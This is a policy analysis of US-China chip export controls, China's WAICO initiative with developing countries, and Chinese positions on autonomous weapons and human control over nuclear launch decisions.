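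China's actions in autumn 2025 suggest that it does not object to export controls in principle. On 29 September Washington issued the affiliates rule, which extended its sanctions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the rule extremely harmful and accused Washington of abusing export controls. On 9 October the ministry announced its own export controls, which also covered companies at least 50% owned by listed ones.

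The Chinese rules also reached beyond China's borders, much as the American ones do. A listed product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value, which is $50 of material in a $50,000 machine. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) compares these terms with American practice but notes that the Chinese rules covered many commercial goods without reference to any national security use.

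China has kept some of its export controls in place during the truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements remain. So does a ban on exports to US military users, which resembles Washington's argument that advanced chips could help the Chinese army. China could reply that it was only answering controls that others had begun, and a ministry spokesman did present the October measures partly as a response to the affiliates rule. Still, the evidence suggests that Beijing objects mainly to being the target of export controls.

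Both governments have bargained with their controls. In November 2025, Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its October measures, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The Business Times describes a wider tacit understanding in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. Each side has accused the other of not fully keeping its commitments. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China said the November 2026 rule violated what the leaders had agreed.

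China threatened countermeasures the day after that rule, but a week later it extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months. Glaser notes that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. Beijing thus avoided a confrontation in November without giving up the threat.

### Why Beijing protests and also holds back

Fear of dependence explains the rationing best. Washington allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within about two years, so a Chinese company that built its systems around the chip could have lost its supply at any time. That was a reason for caution, whatever Chinese officials say about their fears. The explanation fits less well with Chinese companies' heavy use of rented data centres abroad, where Washington could cut off access just as easily. Beijing may have tolerated renting as a stopgap or been unable to stop it.

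Officials wanted to reserve inference for Chinese processors, and considered making companies buy Chinese chips along with the H200, to protect domestic chipmakers. Investors evidently expect chipmakers to gain when American chips are scarce. After the November rule, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%. But protection cannot explain why China objects to the American ban on chip sales, which shields Huawei from Nvidia better than any Chinese tariff could. A government that cared only about chipmakers would protest limits on chipmaking equipment and quietly welcome limits on chips.

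The trade of November 2025 is strong evidence that China uses its mineral controls for bargaining. China's response to the H200 is harder to explain as bargaining, because a government that bargains for access would normally use it once granted. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell, a newer and more powerful line that Trump refused to let Nvidia sell to China. But there is little public evidence that Beijing asked for Blackwell, and the Commerce Ministry denied having asked even for the H20.

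Chinese officials may also have wanted to keep out any hardware that foreigners could use to inspect or control Chinese systems. The H20 summons and the reported worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 both support this reading. But Beijing later let in tens of thousands of H200s under American rules that required testing in the United States and lists of remote users, so it tolerated some foreign scrutiny when the chips were useful enough. Officials could also use security complaints to justify favouring Huawei, so the complaints alone don't prove that they feared inspection.

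China most likely treated imported chips as it did because it feared dependence and wanted to protect its chipmakers, and used minerals to bargain. This fits the threat-and-legitimacy explanation if Chinese leaders see the threat as reliance on American supply rather than just a shortage of chips. To avoid circular reasoning, analysts should use that definition to predict China's reaction to the next American offer before Beijing responds.

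Beijing slowed its own leading AI developers by leaving hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in Hong Kong. A government racing to overtake the United States in AI might be expected to stockpile the best chips it could get while they were available. The decision could still fit a single strategy, but supporters of that explanation would have to argue that the strategy puts self-reliance in chips ahead of progress in models.

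### Do the controls help or hurt safety talks?

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has argued that hardware restrictions weaken safety cooperation. In November 2025 he said it was "hard to imagine" China cooperating closely with the United States on governance while facing such restrictions, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). He also thinks urgent disputes such as export controls draw attention away from AI risks, which seem less immediate.

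The timing gives Sun only limited support. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration the next month. Xi and Biden reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024, while the controls were in force. Talks did resume in May 2026 after the decision to allow H200 sales, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s, and a House committee had just advanced a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, as Fudan University records. In Shenzhen, Xi promised more cooperation on AI three days after the November 2026 rule.

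However, none of these steps required much of China. They show that it will sign declarations and hold talks while under restrictions, but Sun was referring to close cooperation. The controls may also affect the talks themselves. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect Beijing to use AI dialogue as a cover for complaints about export controls. Chinese officials did complain about the controls in Geneva in 2024, where Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led their delegation.

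Others argue that China's need for computing power gives Washington leverage. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that gaps in US rules and their enforcement have kept Washington from fully using this leverage.

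There is good evidence that the controls hurt. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. But pressure produces a concession only if Washington offers to relax something in return, and it does not seem to have offered chips in exchange for a safety commitment. It asked for a share of the revenue in the H200 deal, and in November 2025 it traded relief from export controls for minerals.

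The H200 episode suggests that Washington could not get much in return for a chip that Beijing was unwilling to import in bulk. Blackwell chips or rented computing power might be worth more to China, since its companies have gone to great lengths to use both. China also has leverage, because American manufacturers need its minerals.

Early 2027 should provide better evidence. China's suspensions of its mineral controls expire on 10 and 27 January, and foreign data centres with Chinese AI customers have until about mid-February to obtain American licences. Sun's argument will look much stronger if Beijing calls off the AI dialogue over these disputes. If Beijing instead offers a safety commitment in return for access to rented chips, that will be the first clear example of leverage working.

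## China's AI diplomacy in the Global South

For three years Beijing has presented itself as the government that will help developing countries catch up in AI, even though Chinese companies cannot get all the advanced chips they want. Most developing countries have far fewer of these chips than China does. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the treaty that founded WAICO in Shanghai.

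### From a statement of principles to a treaty

The campaign began in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's statement on how governments should handle AI. It gives development and security equal weight and calls for open and fair governance through dialogue. It also calls for equal rights to AI, a demand that Huang connects with the dispute over chips. The initiative did not commit China to anything, but it gave Chinese diplomats a text to circulate, and two years later China (2025) submitted it to a UN panel on science and technology.

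China wrote the initiative itself, then sought the UN's endorsement. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) says the resolution links AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends, an informal forum of about 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on capacity-building.

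Governments could support the resolution without taking sides, because the General Assembly had already adopted one led by the United States that March. Cai and Guan (2026) note in *The Differentiated Global South* that the March resolution also covered the digital divide and capacity-building in developing countries.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its 13 points cover topics including data centres, networks, data standards and safety, and it names the UN as the "main channel" for governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the safety proposals as detailed but says it is unclear how China would carry them out.

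Li proposed WAICO at the same conference, again with few details. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit that autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that WAICO's timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear. Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country formally announced it would join until the day of the signing. Unlike the earlier steps, WAICO had members with legal obligations, a budget and a secretariat.

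### What WAICO's members signed

The agreement sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Russian government has been more specific. It says WAICO will work to align technical standards, help different AI systems work together and encourage open-source development, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

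WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

In its account of the signing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry does not explain how the Council votes. If the Council needs unanimity, China can block any decision, but so can every other member, including Lesotho. Under majority voting, China could lose, though perhaps not often if many members relied on it for technology. Weighting votes by financial contributions would probably suit China best, since it has by far the largest economy in the organisation. The voting rule is the first thing to check for anyone who suspects that China has kept special powers.

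WAICO members pay annual contributions under Article 9 of the agreement. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that WAICO can also take money from other governments, apparently including non-members. This money could keep contributions low for poor members, but it could also give donors influence over WAICO's work, as happens in other international bodies when donors choose which projects to fund. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes.

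These duties also apply to China, but they are light. Neither the Foreign Ministry's account nor the Russian list of functions includes anything that would require China to change how it develops AI, and neither includes a power to inspect data centres, test models before release or punish members. If WAICO recommended a standard that Chinese companies disliked, Beijing could probably ignore it and suffer only some embarrassment.

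China moved quickly to ratify the WAICO agreement, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Yicai called this proof of China's sincerity and said China would push to get the organisation running. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so WAICO may not yet legally exist.

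360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists the first 29 signatories. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
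| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Chinese Foreign Ministry counts 38 founding members, one more than the two lists name. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29. None was among the eight that followed, either.

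### What China offers and what it may get back

China's offers of help give it influence only if several other things follow. Suppose China trains 50 Zambian officials. They must return to jobs in which they choose technology, and the training must lead them to choose Chinese systems they would not have bought anyway. Those systems must be hard to replace, and that dependence must lead the Zambian government to side with China on a standard or a UN vote. If each of these four steps happened half the time, one programme in 16 would change a decision. The numbers are invented, but because so many steps are needed, the number of trainees is a poor measure of influence.

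Training is among the cheapest things China offers. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* reports that Xi pledged thousands of training places for people from developing countries when he announced WAICO. China already runs workshops and has set up cooperation centres for Laos and for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Basu expects WAICO to extend this network.

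These figures and centres show only what China provides. To measure what it gets in return, researchers would have to compare purchases by the trainees' ministries with those by similar ministries that sent nobody. Good training might even reduce China's influence, because officials who can evaluate AI models are harder to tie to one supplier.

The evidence of adoption is stronger for equipment. Under the Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, China has exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. Basu reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies supply critical parts of the technology that several developing countries use for AI, often because their products are cheaper and easier to install than Western ones. This may give Beijing leverage, although a country with a Huawei phone network can still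 use American models. Basu does not measure how much of any country's AI runs on Chinese equipment, or identify a government that changed its position on AI rules because of that equipment.

China is less able to supply the computing power that advanced AI needs. Cai and Guan consider infrastructure the first barrier for developing countries. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, 369 in China and more than 4,400 in the United States. These counts ignore size, so they are a crude measure of computing power. Still, China is short of chips itself, and exporting Huawei chips leaves fewer for Chinese developers.

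Open-weight models do not involve this trade-off, because one more download costs the developer almost nothing. A health ministry in Kenya could download a Chinese model, adapt it to Swahili and run it on American chips. The Chinese developer could not then switch the model off, raise its price or read patients' records.

A ministry can usually replace a downloaded model more easily than a telecoms network, which ties its owner to the manufacturer for years of repairs and upgrades. This weakens the House Committee on Homeland Security's comparison of Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment. Some Chinese influence could still remain in a model's answers. Basu warns that the model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it.

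Chinese private investors have much less money to offer than American ones. Cai and Guan cite Stanford University figures that put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude loans from Chinese state banks, which could pay for data centres abroad. Article 9 of the WAICO agreement covers the organisation's own budget, not lending to members. Cai and Guan call for a new multilateral fund for capacity-building, so they evidently don't think existing finance is enough.

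China might also hope that other countries will copy its rules. Internet controls are the closest precedent. Basu observes that Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia increasingly use tactics such as shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance, but attributes this mainly to their own politics rather than imitation of China. A foreign AI law that resembles a Chinese one is therefore weak evidence of Chinese influence unless its drafters drew on Chinese texts or advice.

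Technical standards may work better than laws. If Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan all adopted a WAICO standard for connecting AI systems, companies would have a commercial reason to follow it, even if no treaty required it. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority.

Finally, China may gain support at the UN. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN, but the organisation has barely started work. The 2024 resolution cannot be used to test this forecast, because the General Assembly adopted it without a contested vote. WAICO's 38 members hold about a fifth of the Assembly's 193 votes, enough to make their support valuable but far short of a majority.

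### Who joined and who did not

The signatories have very different needs. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University, sort developing countries by their capability in AI and by their priorities in governing it. Capability includes infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, and Cai and Guan treat it as the main cause of a government's choices because it determines which policies are feasible. The table compares their four types with the 37 WAICO signatories that can be named.

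| Type | Main priority | Cai and Guan's examples | WAICO signatories among the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Using AI for development | Most members of the African Union | 13 of the union's 55 members |
| Rule-balancing | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance | Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 7 of its 11 members |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Independence in technology and regulation | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Brazil |
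| External-embedding | Working through regional and global bodies | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Cuba and Dominica |

Proximity to China and existing trade with it probably explain WAICO membership better than a lack of AI capability does. Nearly two-thirds of ASEAN's members and four of the five Central Asian states joined, compared with about a quarter of the African Union's members. If need were the main reason to join, African and island states should have joined at the highest rates. This complicates any later attempt to measure WAICO's effects, because if members buy more Chinese AI than other countries, they may have been doing so before they joined.

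News of WAICO has spread beyond its member countries. Botswana's government newspaper, the Botswana Daily News, celebrated the organization's creation in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but Botswana is not among the 37 named signatories.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed its proposed institutions. The second claim is now out of date, since more than 30 developing countries signed the WAICO agreement two months later. The first may still hold, because joining an organisation with light duties is compatible with Basu's description of governments that use Chinese products selectively, attend Chinese seminars and also see value in human rights safeguards. Participation also carries no conditions tied to political systems or values, according to Tehran Times'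 *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Iran, Brazil and Kenya can therefore all be members without accepting one another's politics.

Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will soon become a "third pole" in AI governance, because its members differ too much in capability, dependence and preferred rules. They expect looser cooperation in areas such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. Their scepticism carries some weight because they work at a Chinese state university and published the report for the conference at which Xi announced WAICO. They even recommend that developing countries include anti-lock-in clauses in agreements with foreign partners, which would protect buyers from dependence on Huawei as much as on Microsoft.

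They also point out that getting developing countries to sign is not hard. In their view, a country is included only if it can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build its own datasets and get computing power. So far, WAICO has produced only a list of signatories.

### Hedging in Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia

Brazil was a founding member of WAICO, but its AI bill closely follows the European Union's approach, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The Rio Times reports that the government continues to seek Western technology and capital, and calls its WAICO membership a hedge. China still gained, because Brazil is the largest economy in Latin America and its presence makes WAICO harder to dismiss as a club of US adversaries. But the EU has so far had more visible influence than China on the content of Brazil's rules.

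Indonesia and Malaysia were both founding members of WAICO, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign. Like Brazil, both fall under the licence requirement in Washington's November 2026 chip rule. WAICO can give them training and a say over standards, but China cannot offer a substitute for Nvidia's chips on the scale their data centres need, so their governments have good reason to stay on working terms with both China and the United States.

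Even Russia, a close partner of China, joined for its own purposes. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian AI products in foreign markets. Some of those sales would presumably be taken from Chinese companies.

Serbia worries Europeans more because it is a candidate for EU membership. Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European research institute, called Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe, but said China's bid for leadership was "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

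### Did American withdrawal change China's effort?

Since Trump returned to office, the United States has offered developing countries a smaller role in writing AI rules. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning American products from chips upwards. A month earlier, the administration had pulled out of the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on cyber capacity-building. It has also cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy. Basu argues that this retreat gives China an opening.

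China's campaign began before the American withdrawal. Beijing launched its initiative in 2023 and won its UN resolution in 2024, both while Joe Biden was president. It proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months after Vance played down AI safety in Paris but before the withdrawals of January 2026. Washington's change of tone may have encouraged China to move from resolutions to a full organisation. But China might have done so anyway, since each of its earlier proposals had also gone further than the last.

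The limited evidence on funding suggests that China invests selectively. Ng found that China has not taken America's place in the international bodies that America has abandoned. Paying for those bodies would mean supporting rules and staff that China did not choose. An organisation in Shanghai brings more prestige for the same money, and China can shape it from the start. American withdrawal has therefore made it cheaper for China to lead, but has not clearly made China more generous. WAICO's first budget, and China's share of it, will be better evidence of China's willingness to pay than the number of Chinese speeches.

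### Prestige, markets or votes

China's main reward so far has been international legitimacy. Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and presented it as an answer to the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) quotes the city's vice-mayor describing the conference after the signing as China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI. China gained this prestige as soon as the conference opened, before anyone had used a Chinese model or cast a vote. The publicity also shows audiences at home that other countries treat China as a leader.

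A commercial motive, unlike prestige, explains why WAICO will work on technical standards and open-source software, two areas in which Chinese companies could benefit. China was already selling equipment abroad through the Digital Silk Road before WAICO existed, and members such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia are large potential markets. But developing countries themselves want open models and compatible systems, so this agenda would also suit a government that only wanted their goodwill. If China accepted the clauses against lock-in that Cai and Guan propose, that would suggest it mainly wants goodwill. Resisting them would suggest it wants customers who cannot easily switch suppliers.

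The smaller members are the best evidence that China is seeking votes. Lesotho is a tiny market, but its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as Brazil's. But if China were mainly collecting votes, it would have tried harder to sign up the Pacific and Caribbean states, which have many votes and small populations. Of these, only Cuba and Dominica are among the named signatories. A few states in the two regions recognise Taiwan, which would make joining awkward, but most do not.

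China also wants sympathy in its dispute with Washington over chips. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference, he warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times read as a rebuke of American policy. A large audience of developing countries makes that complaint look less self-interested, although it cannot get China any chips.

International legitimacy is therefore the best-supported motive, followed by markets. The case that China is seeking votes would be much stronger if WAICO's members jointly opposed a Western proposal on AI, especially if Brazil or Kenya had favoured the proposal before China asked them not to support it.

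## China's positions on military AI and nuclear command

A rule on military AI could keep China from having weapons that its army wants, but supporting the rule could win it goodwill abroad. Most developing countries want a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. In November 2025, 44 states backed a joint paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to UN talks on these weapons. China and the United States did not back it. Five of the 44 states (Brazil, Kazakhstan, Lesotho, Mozambique and Pakistan) later joined China in founding WAICO.

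The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols ban or limit arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. China (2025) calls the convention "the most appropriate forum" for the subject and has said since at least 2018 that a binding agreement is necessary. How much such an agreement would restrict China depends on which weapons it covers.

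### Five conditions for a ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) says states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five characteristics, and regulate "acceptable" ones.

The weapon must be lethal, meaning that it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. A reconnaissance drone is therefore exempt, no matter how little control its operators have over it.

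To fall under the ban, a weapon must also be autonomous, which China defines as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task". On a literal reading, the ban would not cover a weapon if an operator approved a single step.

A weapon meets China's criterion of "impossibility for termination" only if nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon with a working off switch does not meet this criterion, even if nobody is watching closely enough to use the switch.

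The fourth condition is indiscriminate killing, meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of the circumstances or the target. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so this condition limits the ban to weapons that are unlawful to use.

Finally, the weapon must evolve, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected. A weapon whose software stays fixed after launch does not meet this criterion. China concedes that autonomy and evolution both need more specific tests.

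China suggests banning only weapons with "all of the five" characteristics it lists. A lethal weapon can have any of 16 combinations of the other four characteristics, and the ban would cover one of them. China also describes the list as "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could narrow the ban further by adding a sixth. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five criteria, because it would attack their own troops as readily as the enemy's and they could not call it off.

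The model for the ban is the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed the weapons before armies relied on them. But some armies might have found blinding lasers useful.

### A drone swarm that escapes the ban

Suppose an army launches 100 explosive drones against armoured vehicles in an area 20 kilometres square. An officer chooses the area and the type of vehicle. The enemy then jams the radio link, so the drones find, choose and attack targets without further human input until their batteries run out after 40 minutes.

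| China's condition | Does the swarm meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Each drone carries explosives |
| Autonomy | Arguably | Nobody intervenes after launch, but an officer chose the area and the type of target |
| Impossible to stop | Arguably | The drones have a stop command, but jamming blocks it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | The software looks only for armoured vehicles |
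| Evolution | No | The software does not change during the attack |

The drones might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, and nobody could intervene. The swarm would still fall outside the ban, because misidentifying a target is different from killing regardless of the target. Even if the swarm had no stop command, it would meet at most three of the five conditions.

But the swarm does not clearly fit China's description of an acceptable weapon either. Such a weapon must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend it at any time. China does not explain how to treat a weapon in neither category. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, reads the Chinese framework as permitting autonomy in any weapon that does not meet all five conditions for an unacceptable weapon, provided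 that human involvement is "appropriate". China would leave the detailed measures to each government. An army that wanted the swarm could call it acceptable because it has a stop command, whether or not the command works under jamming.

The government experts in the talks use a much broader working description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which the jammed swarm can do. However, the experts were describing the weapons that an agreement would cover in some way, while China's five conditions now describe only the weapons that an agreement might ban.

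In 2018 China proposed the same five conditions as the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, a definition that *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow". Under it, the swarm would have been exempt from regulation as well as prohibition. By 2022 China had accepted that weapons that don't meet all five conditions need some regulation. This was a concession, though a small one if each government writes its own rules.

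### Military AI summits and UN votes

Governments also discuss military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. The summit texts are not legally binding and cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence.

| Occasion | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
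| UN General Assembly committee, November 2023 | First resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | In favour |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Declined | Declined |
| UN General Assembly committee, October 2026 | Resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |

The Call to Action from The Hague contained little beyond appeals for responsible use and more discussion. China endorsed it but not the more detailed text from the military AI summit in Seoul. It acted similarly on civilian AI, signing the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement from the later civilian summit in Seoul.

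China's refusal to sign in A Coruña is harder to explain. Signing could have made it look more cooperative than the United States, as it had in Paris a year earlier, so a government interested mainly in prestige would probably have signed. China prefers to work through the UN, but that had not stopped it from signing in The Hague. The army may have objected to the text, although there is no public evidence of this.

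Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives several reasons why the United States declined. Washington feared that international rules would slow its development of military AI and erode its lead. It also preferred to write rules with allies rather than with China, and it wanted to stay ambiguous about autonomous weapons. China has no similar group of allies to write rules with, but its army could share the other two concerns.

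The votes took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved the call for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to Fakti's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China abstained, as it had in 2023, whereas the US position had changed since then.

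China had therefore declined to support negotiations on the kind of agreement it says it wants. It attributes this to timing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe" in 2024 and "when the conditions are mature" in 2025. As long as it does not specify the conditions, China can endorse a treaty in principle without having to negotiate one. Abstaining also spared it from voting with the United States and Russia against more than 160 states, including many developing countries whose support it seeks.

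### The Geneva conference of November 2026

China joined a consensus in Geneva at least once in 2026. On 4 September, experts meeting there adopted a report with elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to a transcript of a United Nations preparatory meeting. The experts left open whether the agreement would be binding.

The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with those elements. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Campaigners quoted in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger.

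China looked better than either of them after the conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase probably covers very different degrees of commitment. The same list includes European and NATO states, yet Britain, France and Germany also resisted a binding law and argued for a voluntary agreement.

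China could also sound willing to negotiate with little risk that negotiations would follow. Russia had stalled the talks from the opening day, and under the consensus rule its objection was enough to prevent a negotiating mandate. Any other state that opposed a mandate could stay quiet and let Russia take the blame. China's abstention three weeks earlier is better evidence of its position, because no single country could block the resolution in New York.

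### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

China's narrowest and most clearly worded commitment on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

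The commitment covers only the decision to launch, not the steps leading up to it. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and predicts with 99% confidence that 20 missiles will land in ten minutes. Chinese leaders have no time to check the warning, so they order a counterattack. Even if the warning was false, China would have kept its commitment because a human made the decision. The commitment also does not mention conventional weapons, define "control" or provide any way to check compliance.

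The Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months before Lima, went further. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, which would cover the satellite warning as well as the launch order. The United States had adopted almost the same wording as national policy in 2022. The blueprint dealt with many other subjects, so outsiders cannot tell whether this passage kept China from endorsing it, but China did accept the narrower formula at Lima.

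The difference between the two formulas matters more as warning times shrink. The US Defense Department reports that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. A military that plans to respond that quickly has a reason to use AI to analyse warnings.

Chinese leaders gave up little in Lima when they agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Communist Party insists on absolute control over the army, and its leaders would be unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons even without this promise. The promise could still reassure an American planner who feared that China was automating its response, but it ruled out nothing that either side is known to have wanted, and neither could easily detect a breach.

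Later statements are broader but less reliable. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, all reported in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without human involvement. The drone swarm satisfies the last version because an officer launched it, but it fails the first because the drones chose whom to attack without anyone's involvement.

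China has not confirmed any of the three. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in general terms in Shenzhen for AI to be kept under human control. He had made a similar call at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase could cover weapons, but it could equally refer to a chatbot or a hacking agent. Only an American official described a commitment after Shenzhen, whereas both governments had published the same one after Lima.

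Bessent also said that the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons, but Frudd does not report that they renewed the Lima commitment. As the Geneva conference was ending, American delegates pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but the delegates still resisted a binding treaty.

### What the Chinese army says and buys

Chinese diplomats usually present military AI as a danger to manage. At the convention's 2021 review conference, the arms-control envoy Li Song said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The 2025 working paper puts more weight on protecting civilians and following the laws of war, but also asks for a balance with "legitimate military security needs".

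China's defence policy documents treat AI as something the army must acquire quickly. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines.

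*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University report, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and target-recognition software. The report estimated that the army was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on such systems. These figures predate today's most capable models and leave out secret contracts, so they are probably a poor guide to current spending. The contracts also reveal little about how much the army lets weapons act on their own, since an "autonomous vehicle" may be an attack drone or a supply truck.

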